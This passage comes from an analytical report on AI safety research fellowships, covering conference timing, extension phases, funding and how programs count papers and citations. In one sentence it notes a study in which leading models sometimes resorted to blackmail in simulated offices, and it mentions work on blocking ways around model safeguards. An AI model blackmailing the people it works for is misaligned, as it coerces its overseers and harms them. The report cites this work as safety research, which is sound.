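It is unrealistic to treat the rounds as independent, mainly because a paper keeps most of its strengths and weaknesses from one round to the next. If 50 of 100 papers are strong, with a 50% chance of acceptance in each round, and 50 are weak, with a 10% chance, the average is still 30%, and 30 papers get in the first time. But 45 of the 70 that remain are weak, so only 17 get in during the second round and about 10 in the third. The totals are 47% after two rounds and 57% after three, compared with 51% and 66% if the rounds were independent.

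Good reviews can help authors fix a real problem, which raises the chance of acceptance next time. Delay can lower it if another group publishes the same finding or newer models make the experiments look dated. ICLR also keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public under the authors' names, so a later reviewer may come across the earlier criticism. For this reason, ICLR asks first-time authors who aren't completely certain that their paper is correct to "please keep working rather than submitting now". A fellow trying to meet the September deadline with an unfinished project should probably take that advice.

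The calculation also assumes that someone resubmits every rejected paper, and some authors never do.

### Three papers from start to acceptance

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, began as a MATS project. The method compares a model's internal activity on contrasting pairs of answers, then uses the difference to push its behavior in either direction, for example toward less flattery. The project built on an existing idea. Three other fellows and their co-authors had already steered models with single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, listed on MATS's research page and dated August 20, 2023.

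Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so experiments on that model can't have begun earlier. The preprint came out in December, nearly five months later, about twice the length of a 10-week main phase. The paper appeared at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing, about 13 months after the experiments could have begun.

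The subliminal learning paper took about as long but followed a different route. Anthropic planned to bring in its first fellows in mid-March 2025, and Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* dates the preprint to July 20. If the work began when the fellows arrived, the preprint took about 18 weeks to appear, slightly longer than Anthropic's current four-month program. The fellows still had about two months left of their planned six.

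The preprint drew useful questions at once. One reader commented on the announcement by Cloud and colleagues that they had reproduced the main result, and asked whether it held when the first model was trained to like owls instead of just instructed to. The authors replied that they had tried this successfully and mentioned it in a footnote. The journal version also reports that replication. *Nature* published the final paper on April 15, 2026, nearly nine months after the preprint. According to *Subliminal Learning*, an unsigned summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, the authors had added new experiments and repeated the work on Gemma, Google's family of models.

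*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* was more than one fellow's project. The preprint had eight authors, and in the published paper's acknowledgments they credit other people with help on computing, logistics and figures. *Nature* is a journal, so the authors didn't have to meet a conference deadline, but they could have tried for ICLR's in September 2025, nine weeks after the preprint.

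The third paper took the least time. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, attributes LASR's NeurIPS 2025 oral to the program's Spring 2025 cohort, though LASR doesn't name the paper in its announcements. The submission deadline was May 15, 2025, so a team that spent 12 weeks on its project before submitting would have started around February 20. NeurIPS announced decisions on September 18. If the team did start in late February, the project took about seven months from start to acceptance, and more than half of that was review. The conference was held in early December.

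All three are unusually visible successes. They show that a short program can produce a very successful paper, given between seven and 13 months and often more people than a single fellow, but not how often this happens or how long an ordinary project takes. LASR reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its Spring 2025 cohort, so even there the other half had to find another venue or remain preprints.

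### Can AI agents shorten the schedule?

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now write and run much of the code for an experiment. LASR Labs trains its fellows in "automating research workflows". Its Winter 2027 announcement, unlike the summer one, includes an interest in automated research among the reasons to apply. But LASR hasn't shortened the program or made the teams smaller.

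In the 400-hour budget above, halving the time for experiments would save 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. The project would still take 310 hours, because the fellow would have to choose a question, check the results and write them up. Checking could take longer if the fellow hasn't written the code. But a LASR team that divided its time in the same proportions would save 2.7 of its 12 weeks, which would almost make up for an ICLR deadline three weeks before the end of the program.

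Judgment is harder to delegate to AI agents than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. Still, the result suggests that a fellow with capable agents would need to spend time deciding what an experiment shows and whether it answers the question. A mentor's hour a week also helps most with these decisions.

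ICLR's call for papers similarly tells newcomers that a typical paper involves far more work than any current agent can produce on its own. ICLR cites no test to support this, and the claim appears in a note meant to discourage weak submissions, so it is better evidence of what the organizers expect than of what agents can do. ICLR also suggests that experienced authors can perhaps now finish in half the time the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago, and asks them for more ambitious "slow science" instead.

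If reviewers come to share that expectation, fellows will have to spend much of the time they save improving their papers. Competition has the same effect. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025 and more than twice as many in 2026, but accepted about 27% in both years. AI tools probably explain only part of the increase. But when everyone works faster, more papers arrive at the same deadline, and no author's chances improve. Faster work doesn't shorten the review period either. A fellow who saves two weeks will usually gain more by spending them on the checks that short projects tend to skip than by finishing early.

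## What happens in an extension phase?

MATS has published more about how its extension phase works than any other program that offers one. The extension lasts 6 or 12 months and covers much of the conference cycle that the main phase misses. For example, the Autumn 2026 cohort finished on December 4, and extensions normally start about two weeks later. A fellow with a six-month extension could submit to ICML in January, answer the reviewers in spring and hear the decision on May 3. If ICML rejected the paper, the fellow could send it to NeurIPS and would probably have about a month of support left. A fellow with a 12-month extension would probably still have support when NeurIPS announced its decisions.

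MATS offered much less in 2024 than it does now. The table compares its current terms with those of the April–July 2024 extension, which MATS described in a retrospective written mainly by Henning Bartsch.

| | April–July 2024 | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Size | 36 fellows | 70–80 fellows in recent cohorts |
| Acceptance | 72% of 50 applicants | About 80% of applicants |
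| Living costs | Outside grants, which fellows had to secure | $7,680 a month and housing, arranged by MATS |
| Place of work | London 45%, Berkeley 11%, remote 45% | Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C.; remote if the mentor endorses it |

### Who gets an extension

Applicants need a strong project and an endorsement from their mentor, whose opinion seems to count most. In *Research Plan* (2024), its instructions for the Summer 2024 cohort, MATS told fellows that it would base its decision mainly on the mentor's assessment, and that they should assume the mentor would read their research plan and take it into account. For the following summer, MATS (2025) relied largely on the endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan, which adds a second opinion from people who have no working relationship with the fellow.

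The 2024 plan was two to five pages long, and MATS expected fellows to spend five to eight hours writing it. Fellows had to outline what they would do after the main phase if the first part of the project succeeded. Graders also considered whether the timetable was realistic and how it would change if the research failed. Because MATS assigns the plan around the middle of the main phase, fellows have to write it before they have finished most of their experiments.

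Mentors usually want their fellows to continue. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors in the Winter 2023-24 cohort rated how strongly they believed each fellow should get support for further research, with an average of 8.1 out of 10 across 56 fellows. Fifty of the cohort's 63 fellows applied for the 2024 extension, and MATS accepted 36, or 57% of the whole cohort.

More recent acceptance figures are harder to compare because MATS reports some as a share of fellows who apply and others as a share of all fellows. It says that about 80% of fellows who apply get in, and gives a figure of more than 80% for Winter 2027. Its Summer 2026 announcement said that about 75% of all fellows continue, and for Autumn 2026 it said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension.

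If MATS accepts 80% of applicants and 75% of all fellows continue, then about 94% of fellows apply. At that acceptance rate, no more than 80% of all fellows could continue, even if everyone applied. The figures may come from different cohorts, but the Autumn 2026 announcement probably left out the words "who apply".

These figures all suggest that most fellows who want an extension get one. MATS describes extension fellows as "selected from the strongest main-program fellows" in a job advertisement, *Extension Program Manager* (2026), but this overstates how selective the process is, since it turns away only about one applicant in five. Getting into the main phase is much harder.

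### Who pays for the extra months

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, recommended a grant of $245,000 to Conjecture, an AI company, for a London extension of the third MATS cohort. A year later, fellows had to find independent funding for their extensions, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on catastrophic risks. MATS treated a grant as evidence that someone outside the program thought the research was worthwhile.

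This system gave fellows extra work in the middle of a 10-week project. The research plan doubled as a draft grant application, which saved some of that work, but a fellow whose project later changed significantly might have to go back to the Long-Term Future Fund for advice. Fellows who used the London office also received individual bills for it, which added paperwork for everyone. During the Winter 2023-24 program, fellows came to rate funding as a bigger career obstacle, and mentorship and several other obstacles as smaller.

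Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records a grant of $709,567 in October 2024 to AI Safety Support, a charity that paid MATS stipends. The grant was enough for up to 10 mentors and fellows to continue their research, or about $71,000 each if split equally among 10 people.

The exact date when fellows stopped having to raise their own money is unclear. By March 2025, MATS was advertising an extension of 6 to 12 months. In an older set of answers, updated with dates for Winter 2026, MATS still offered 4 to 6 months and told fellows to find funding midway through the program. Those answers also included Summer 2025 dates, so some of the rules may also have been outdated. For Summer 2026, MATS called the extension "fully-funded".

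The current stipend is 20% higher than in the main phase. For Autumn 2026, MATS also offered extension fellows $8,000 a month for compute. At these rates, a 12-month extension costs about $188,000 per fellow, not counting housing, office space and staff. MATS therefore has a reason to be selective about projects, even if it accepts most of the people who apply.

### Less of the mentor, more of the research manager

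Fellows in the extension keep their mentor but usually have less contact with them. MATS doesn't publish how many hours of mentoring fellows typically get in this phase. Fellows from the 2024 group advised later fellows to expect much less frequent contact than in the main phase, to agree in advance on how much help the mentor would give, and to have a plan in case the mentor was absent.

Research managers fill part of the gap. The 2023 trial of research management with Ethan Perez's fellows took place during an extension, and by the following spring MATS was offering it to every extension fellow. The London team, which had grown to the equivalent of two full-time staff, met fellows weekly and helped them prepare conference papers.

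In 2024, fellows found research managers more helpful during the extension than in the main phase. MATS attributes much of the difference to fellows having less of their mentor's time and more independence. One fellow credited a research manager with helping him move from "stupid/crackpot ideas to deeper understanding and solid results". But some fellows needed very little help, and others, especially junior ones who had rarely worked with a manager, didn't know what to ask for. MATS concluded that its managers should sometimes give more explicit direction.

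A research manager can't replace the company of a cohort, though. Fellows had fewer events and commitments in the extension, and most liked the freedom, but some felt isolated or missed the energy of working alongside others. Nearly half worked remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. Early in the extension, Rocket and colleagues reported that 56% were working in London. The later figure was 45%, so about four people who had planned to work there probably ended up elsewhere.

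Fellows had the most company in London. They could attend short talks on Tuesdays and hear visiting speakers on Thursdays, and they discussed their projects with safety researchers at Google DeepMind's offices. UK visa rules also let fellows from abroad do independent research for up to six months, while the US typically limited visits to three. But 17% of the fellows who signed up for the London office used it little or not at all. Former fellows advised newcomers to look for collaborators early, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

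### How the 2024 extension went

MATS surveyed 16 people toward the end of the extension and 18 people about five months afterward, when it also held interviews. Most of the first group had worked in London, so remote fellows' problems may have been more common than that survey suggests. At most half of the 36 fellows answered each survey.

Almost all fellows extended because they wanted to continue their research. After 10 weeks, they felt they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that outsiders could easily judge. Sara Price, a fellow, thought it might be the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

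The conference calendar limited that freedom. The extension began on April 1, just over seven weeks before the NeurIPS deadline on May 22. The deadline for an ICML workshop on how models work internally came a week after that. A fellow who met either deadline had about two months left to improve the paper or try something new. If NeurIPS took as long to review papers that year as it did in 2026, the reviews arrived in early August, after the extension had ended on July 25. Fellows who submitted there probably had to answer reviewers after their support ended.

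Nobody dropped out, and everyone worked full-time, though some had trouble with motivation and productivity. Fellows split evenly on whether their output had fallen below, met or exceeded their original goals, so about a third fell short even after about six months of research across both phases. MATS doesn't report what those goals were, and they may have been too ambitious, so the split is better evidence of the fellows' expectations than of the quality of their research.

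The career results were also mixed. By early December 2024, 61% of the 18 people in the follow-up survey were working full-time on AI safety, a third were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing a PhD. One had co-founded an organization, and three had no paid position. Most had hoped to join a company building the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety.

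### Did 43% or 57% publish a peer-reviewed paper?

MATS gives two versions of the group's publication record. In the summary, MATS says that 75% of fellows published results in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". These results included blog posts and code as well as papers. That would mean 57% of 75%, or about 43% of all fellows, had work accepted at a conference. Later in the retrospective, MATS says that around 57% of "the total cohort" published a peer-reviewed paper.

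In one place, MATS describes 57% as a share of the fellows who published something, and in the other as a share of all fellows. It probably had one figure and described it wrongly in one of the two places. Both descriptions could be right if 43% of all fellows had conference papers and another 14% had peer-reviewed papers elsewhere, such as in journals, but then two separate calculations would have produced 57% by coincidence. Nothing else in the retrospective shows which description is right.

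The number of people the figures cover is also unclear. MATS's career figures match the 18 people in the follow-up survey, since 61% is 11 of 18 and 22% is four. The publication figures don't match, because 75% of 18 is 13.5 people. Among groups of up to 36, only a group of 28 could produce both 75% and 57% after ordinary rounding. In that group, 21 people would have published something, and either 12 or 16 would have had a paper accepted. MATS doesn't mention a group of 28. It may have combined survey answers with what its staff knew, or rounded loosely.

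If the figures did come from about 18 people, the two versions would differ by only two or three fellows, and the outcomes of the other 18 would be unknown. If 10 respondents had a peer-reviewed paper, for example, the share of the whole group could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the others had one, to 78%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but fellows with a paper may have been more willing to answer.

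The evidence suggests that roughly half of the fellows MATS knew about had an accepted paper by December 2024. MATS doesn't separate workshop papers from main-conference papers, so the share with a main-conference paper could be lower. Some papers may also have been under review at ICLR at the time, so the eventual share could be higher.

### Which remedies MATS adopted

In the retrospective, MATS proposed adding a little structure without taking away fellows' independence. It suggested soft milestones that followed conference deadlines, because fellows tended to concentrate on immediate tasks and neglect planning. Its 2026 job advertisement shows which ideas have since become part of the staff's work:

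| Proposed after the 2024 extension | Staff duties in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal start and end, with better help for people leaving | Onboarding and offboarding |
| Soft milestones tied to conference deadlines | Program milestones, with no stated link to conferences |
| A clear guide to research managers' services | A handbook for extension fellows, contents not described |
| More career coaching | Professional-development sessions |
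| Regular exchanges within the cohort, including remote fellows | Workshops, seminars and events, mostly on site |

MATS seems to have adopted most of the general ideas, but the advertisement doesn't show how well they work. The link to conference deadlines is the least certain of these. Research managers now help fellows with conference submissions, so many projects probably follow those deadlines whether or not MATS sets official milestones around them. MATS also arranges handovers between research managers and offers some fellows more than one extension.

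The two biggest changes, more time and guaranteed money, weren't among the remedies in the retrospective. They probably matter more than a set of milestones, because they let fellows answer reviewers and resubmit without first applying for a grant.

MATS now says that fellows "typically" have at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference by the end of the extension, but it gives no rate. The timing makes this difficult to achieve with main-conference papers alone. A Summer 2026 fellow with a six-month extension will finish around mid-March. Of the three main conferences, only ICLR announces decisions during that period, in December, and all three accept only about one paper in four. Most of these fellows would have a publication by then only if they each submitted several papers, their papers were unusually strong, or MATS counted workshop papers. The claim is more plausible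 for fellows who stay 12 months, since they can get decisions from two or three conferences.

### Extensions at other programs

Pivotal Research, which runs a full-time fellowship of about nine weeks in London, offers an extension similar to MATS's. According to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, a listing for the early 2026 round, 70% of fellows in the previous cohort who applied for an extension received funding for up to six months.

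SPAR lets the people working on a project decide whether to continue it. Its Spring 2026 schedule listed an ["optional continuation"] after May 16, with no end date. SPAR says that many mentors and fellows keep working together and that this leads to publications, but it doesn't say how many continue. Some mentors also invite fellows back for another project or hire them.

SPAR doesn't promise a stipend for this period. Many fellows can continue for a few hours a week without one, because they are part-time and often already have a job or a degree course. They do need a mentor who is willing to continue, because SPAR has no separate process for fellows to request more time.

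Anthropic has been less specific about extensions. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, it offered its weekly stipend for four months "with possible extension", but didn't explain who could get an extension or how long it might last. In its invitation for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic mentions only the four months. An applicant would be wise to choose a project that fits within four months, and to ask the mentor early what would happen if it took longer.

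## What do programs report about their publications, and what do the figures count?

Programs report most publication figures in advertising, such as their home pages and calls for applicants, usually in one line and without explaining how they counted. The table gives the latest figure from each of four programs.

| Program | Date | Figure | Unit | Type of output | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
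| MATS | August 2026 | More than 215 | Papers | "Papers" in one place, "research publications" in another | None, though MATS counts over 630 fellows |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | By October 2026 | Over 65% | Fellows | "Published work" | More than 200 fellows |
| LASR Labs | By September 2026 | 3 | Papers | Main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025 | None |
| SPAR | Late 2025 | "Most" | Projects | Published papers or preprints | None |

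### What lies behind each figure

MATS has updated its totals several times in a year. In its call for Summer 2026 applicants, it listed 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and over 7,400 citations. By May 2026, it had 527 alumni, more than 200 publications and over 12,300 citations. In August, when it announced a longer placement called the MATS Residency, it reported over 630 researchers, 215 papers and 17,000 citations.

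Between May and August, MATS added about 100 fellows but only about 15 papers to its totals, so the number of papers per fellow fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. The Summer 2026 cohort, in which 108 people had accepted places, was finishing at about that time, and MATS seems to have counted them before most could have published anything. The fall therefore doesn't mean that fellows had become less productive.

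Neither number shows how many fellows have a paper, so neither is a publication rate. MATS could probably calculate one. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis on the same separate website as the Summer 2026 matching figures, uses a MATS tracker with paper and citation counts for each fellow. It reports that the tracker has 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0, all before Summer 2026. That is more than the 527 alumni MATS had in May from every cohort, so some people probably appear more than once. Anyone calculating a rate would have to merge the duplicates first.

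Anthropic reports a percentage of fellows, but it has changed what that percentage measures. In a call for applications that closed in January 2026, it said that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had "produced papers". In its latest call, it says that over 65% of fellows since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship. The earlier figure may have included drafts and submissions, since a fellow can produce a paper that hasn't been published. The newer figure may include more kinds of output, since Anthropic's examples of fellows' work include a method for tracing a model's internal steps, released as open-source code.

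The newer figure also covers more recent fellows. Those who started in July 2026 would have worked until about November, after applications for the next cohort had closed. If Anthropic included them among its 200, some were still working on their projects. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the first 100 fellows and 50 of the next 100 had published by the time of the count. The overall rate would be 65%, even if the second group eventually reached 80% too.

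LASR Labs has usually reported its publications by team. In its call for Summer 2025, it said that four of its five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. Nine of 10 projects over the two years therefore had papers accepted, but most or all of these were at workshops, which review papers less strictly than main conferences do.

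For 2025, LASR Labs highlights its three main-conference papers at NeurIPS and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop, but doesn't say how many papers its teams submitted. Nawab gives a 50% acceptance rate at NeurIPS for the Spring 2025 cohort, so if all three papers came from that cohort, its teams submitted six. However, one of the three could have come from an earlier team that expanded its workshop paper. The 2024 rate was 100%, but it covers workshops, while the 2025 rate probably covers the main conference, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a decline. A 50% rate would be about twice the main track's overall acceptance rate that year.

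SPAR makes the broadest claim and gives the least detail. It says that most projects lead to "published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors" and that ICML and NeurIPS have accepted its research, but it gives no count and no list of project outcomes. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects from a single round. In a round of exactly 90, "most" could mean that anywhere from 46 to 90 projects led to a paper or preprint.

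SPAR's publication rate would also depend on which projects are counted. Some of the projects it offered for Spring 2026 may never have found a fellow, so counting all of them could make the rate too low. Counting only projects at Demo Day could make it too high, because a team that gave up in week 6 might have nothing to present.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

MATS reported a publication rate for its alumni once before, when the program was much smaller. In its 2024 survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since the program.

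The 68% figure represents about 49 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. The true rate for all alumni could be anywhere from about 31%, if nobody who ignored the survey had published, to about 85%, if all of them had. As with the extension survey, published alumni may have been more willing to answer, so 68% is probably too high.

The survey also defined publication broadly. The most common type, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share their work. A LessWrong post can contain careful research and get detailed criticism from readers, but authors can post without review, and some posts can be written in an afternoon. The 68% is therefore more comparable to SPAR's "papers or preprints" than to LASR's acceptances, though even SPAR's wording is narrower than the survey's.

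MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another unsigned analysis on the separate website, warns that the survey was opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". Respondents reported their own publications, so a rate based on their answers would probably be too high as well.

### One paper, four authors

A count of papers and a count of published fellows can give very different impressions of the same work. If four of a program's 10 fellows write one paper together, the program has one paper, but 40% of its fellows are published authors. The table compares this with two other ways four fellows, or one, could have spent their time.

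| What the 10 fellows did | Papers | Papers per fellow | Fellows with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrote one paper together | 1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Four each wrote a separate paper | 4 | 0.4 | 40% |
| One wrote four papers, the others none | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |

A program that wanted to look productive could truthfully advertise the 40% in the first case and the four papers in the third. A survey could also overcount by asking each of the four co-authors how many papers they had written and adding up the answers, which would count one paper four times.

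In real projects too, the number of papers can differ from the number of people who wrote them. MATS's page on its Summer 2023 cohort lists *The Reversal Curse* and *Taken out of context*, two papers on how language models use what they learn in training. The same four fellows co-wrote both, so they add two to a count of papers and four to a count of people. MATS's main research page also lists one of the four, Meg Tong, as a fellow on a third paper, about models that flatter their users.

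Whether LASR counts teams or fellows makes less difference, because half of its teams contain roughly half of its fellows. Anthropic's figure is harder to convert into a number of papers. At least 130 fellows have published, but they could have written 130 separate papers or, in teams of three, fewer than 45.

### When two programs count the same work

Some papers appear in more than one program's records. MATS's page for its Summer 2024 cohort lists *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which 16 leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated offices, and identifies three of the eight authors as MATS fellows. Anthropic describes the same study as the work of its own fellows. MATS also lists *Rapid Response*, on blocking new ways around a model's safeguards after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic credits an Anthropic fellow with what appears to be the same method.

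Both programs may have a fair claim to the same paper, because Anthropic researchers mentor at MATS and a fellow can move from one program to the other. Adding the two programs' totals would count each shared paper twice, and so would comparing the programs as if their papers were all separate.

MATS lists *Agentic Misalignment* under one of its cohorts, but the abstract cites a work from 2025, so the paper came out at least four months after that cohort's main phase ended. MATS apparently sorts papers by who wrote them, and includes research that fellows finished in an extension or a later job. That is a reasonable way to describe what alumni have achieved, but a reader could easily mistake the list for a record of what the cohort produced in 10 weeks.

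### Which cohort worked on the debate paper?

MATS also credits the Summer 2024 cohort with contributing to a paper on debate that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024, but this is almost impossible given the dates.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether someone without the relevant information can find the right answer by judging an argument between two AI models that have it. The models read a short story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story. After following a debate, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% with no help. The conference record lists the paper as both an oral and a Best Paper.

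The ICML deadline for full papers was February 1, 2024, and Khan and colleagues posted their preprint eight days later. The MATS Summer 2024 program ran from June 17 to August 23. A new fellow in that cohort could at most have helped with the preprint's final revision, dated July 25.

MATS names two of the debate paper's 10 authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, as its fellows. On its pages about them, MATS places both in the Summer 2023 cohort and says Hughes worked on the paper during the program. MATS also lists the paper on its Summer 2023 page, so a reader who tallied awards by cohort could count it twice.

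Summer 2023 is therefore the right cohort, although the fellows can't have finished the work in its eight-week research phase. The human-judge experiments alone took nine weeks, five for trial runs and four for the final test. Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The cohort had a four-month extension, and Hughes and Valentine probably did much of their part then.

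Hughes ran the experiments with language models, Valentine ran those with people, and Akbir Khan of University College London led the project. According to the acknowledgments, MATS funded Hughes and Valentine "for part of the project". The other authors worked at University College London, Anthropic, Redwood and FAR AI, a nonprofit research group. MATS could accurately say that two Summer 2023 fellows co-wrote an award-winning paper, but not that MATS produced it alone.

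The mistake may have come from the date of the award, which ICML presented in July 2024, during the Summer 2024 cohort. The dates on MATS's cohort pages wouldn't have helped anyone catch it. MATS dates the paper August 17, 2026, two and a half years after the preprint, and gives 11 other papers on the page the same date. These dates are probably when someone updated the entries, so readers can't use them to tell how long a paper took to appear.

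### What citation totals measure

MATS also reports on its website that its fellows' papers have more than 17,000 citations and an organizational h-index of 59. This h-index means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each, but fewer than 60 have at least 60.

Citations are spread unevenly across the papers on the two cohort pages. The h-indexes in the table were calculated from the papers on each page.

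| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 18 | 35 |
| Total citations | 3,857 | 1,215 |
| Mean per paper | 214 | 35 |
| Median per paper | 56 | 15 |
| Share held by the most-cited work | 51%, two papers | 32%, one paper |
| h-index | 16 | 17 |

The Summer 2023 cohort has more than three times as many citations as the Summer 2024 cohort but a slightly lower h-index. Two papers account for most of the difference in citations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which presents a method for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, has 1,062 citations. *Representation Engineering*, which is about reading and changing concepts inside a model, has 924. Without these two papers, the Summer 2023 total would fall by about half, to 1,871, but the h-index would only drop from 16 to 14.

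An h-index is less sensitive than a total to one or two famous papers, but it still depends on a minority of the work. MATS's h-index of 59 depends on roughly 59 of its more than 215 papers, and it would be the same whether the other 150 or so had no citations or 58 each. The measure also favors older and larger organizations. Papers collect citations for years and almost never lose them, so an organization's h-index rises even if its new work is no better. MATS reported an h-index of 37 in its call for Summer 2026 applicants and 59 less than a year later.

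The comparison between the two cohorts isn't quite fair either, because the Summer 2023 papers had an extra year to collect citations. MATS also seems to have updated the Summer 2023 page in 2026 and the other cohort's page in December 2025.

Citation totals also give a program full credit for papers its fellows helped write. *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, two of them MATS fellows. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a test of dangerous knowledge in language models with 390 citations, has more than 50 authors, and MATS names one fellow. MATS lists Shashwat Goel as a fellow on *Representation Engineering* but not on *The WMDP Benchmark*, which he also co-wrote. MATS may have a good reason, such as which project he worked on during the program, but it doesn't explain its rule. Dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors would give a program less credit for large collaborations,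 but it would also undervalue a fellow who did most of the work.

### What a comparable report would need

AI Safety Camp lists its 2025 projects individually, with the team members and a summary of each. MATS names the fellows on nearly every paper on its research page, though one recent entry, an essay about sharing wealth after AI takes over most work, lists no fellow. Neither list alone gives a publication rate, but adding a few more fields would make it possible to calculate one.

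The table shows how one project's entry could look, using the debate paper.

| Field | Entry for the debate paper |
|---|---|
| Program and cohort | MATS, Summer 2023 |
| End of the main phase and of any extension | Exact dates needed; MATS gives eight weeks of research and a four-month extension |
| Fellows on the project | John Hughes and Dan Valentine |
| Other authors | Eight |
| Each output, with its type and date | Preprint, February 9, 2024; main-conference paper, ICML 2024 |
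| Work done in the program | Experiments with language models and human judges; MATS funded part of the project |
| Other programs claiming the work | None known |
| Date of the count | December 5, 2026 |

If programs listed a stable identifier for each paper, such as its preprint number, readers could match the preprint with the conference version and remove duplicates across programs. Programs would also have to state how many fellows and projects started in each cohort, including people who left early. Summer 2023 had 60 fellows, so a complete report would account for all 60, whether or not they wrote anything.

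Projects without a paper need entries too, marked as stopped, in progress, under review or not intended to produce a paper. The last label matters for the newer MATS tracks, where a fellow may spend the program starting an organization. Readers could then choose the denominator and calculate, for example, the share of fellows with a main-conference paper 18 months after the main phase.

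## How far do time, extension and selection explain who publishes?

MATS's publication tracker is the most detailed record of which fellows publish after a mentorship program. It covers 382 fellows from five cohorts, of whom 215 (56%) had at least one publication by May 2026. MATS also advertised 215 papers in August, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the tracker figure counts people. The publication rate ranged from 14% in one group of fellows to 94% in another, and much of that variation may have little to do with how well the program worked.

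The figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website separate from MATS's own. It was generated on May 10, 2026 to help plan admissions for the Autumn 2026 cohort. MATS doesn't seem to have published or confirmed the site's figures, though some are close to official ones. The site lists 96 fellows for the Summer 2025 cohort, and MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98. The data are probably real, but outsiders can't check how MATS collected them. The site's figures also don't separate preprints, workshop papers and main-conference papers.

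MATS numbers its cohorts, calling the main phase of the Winter 2023-24 cohort 5.0 and its extension 5.1. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists each person under the latest phase they took part in, so people in a .1 group had an extension, unlike those in a .0 group. The percentages in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Cohort | Published, no extension (.0) | Published, with extension (.1) |
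|---|---|---|
| 5, Winter 2023-24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6, Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7, Winter 2024-25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8, Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Cohorts 5–8 together | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |
| 9, Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No group listed |

### How much is simply time?

The Winter 2026 cohort's 14% is low mostly because the count was so early. MATS scheduled that program for January 5 to March 27, so its fellows had about six weeks between the end of the main phase and the count. The analysis gives this as about six months, but only four months passed between the program's first day and the count. The NeurIPS deadline was May 6, four days before the count, and a team that submitted there might not have posted its preprint yet.

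This cohort also differs from the other .0 groups. Many of the 87 fellows had probably just begun an extension, but the tracker doesn't list them separately.

Even 14% may be too high for work done in the program. The 87 fellows averaged 2.2 citations each, or about 190 in total, while the Summer 2025 fellows without an extension averaged 0.9 after seven more months. New papers seldom collect citations that fast. The tracker may include some papers that fellows wrote before MATS, or count one popular paper several times because several fellows co-wrote it.

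Combining the extended and other fellows in each cohort shows how the rate changes with follow-up time:

| Cohort | Time since the main phase | Fellows with a publication |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 weeks | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| 8 | 8–9 months | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 7 | A little over a year | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 6 | 20 months | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 5 | About 26 months | 33 of 51 (65%) |

Most of the increase seems to come in the first year or so. This fits the conference calendar, since by then a fellow has usually had time to post a preprint and hear from at least one conference. But MATS counted five different groups of people rather than following one group over time, so the table can't show that publication stops after a year.

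The oldest cohort has a lower rate than the two after it, despite having had the most time. Its fellows may have been less experienced, or MATS may have lost touch with some of them. How the analysis assigns people to cohorts could also matter. The Winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, but the tracker lists only 51. Anyone who came back for a later cohort would be listed there instead, and returning fellows are probably more committed to research than average.

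### Does an extension cause more publications?

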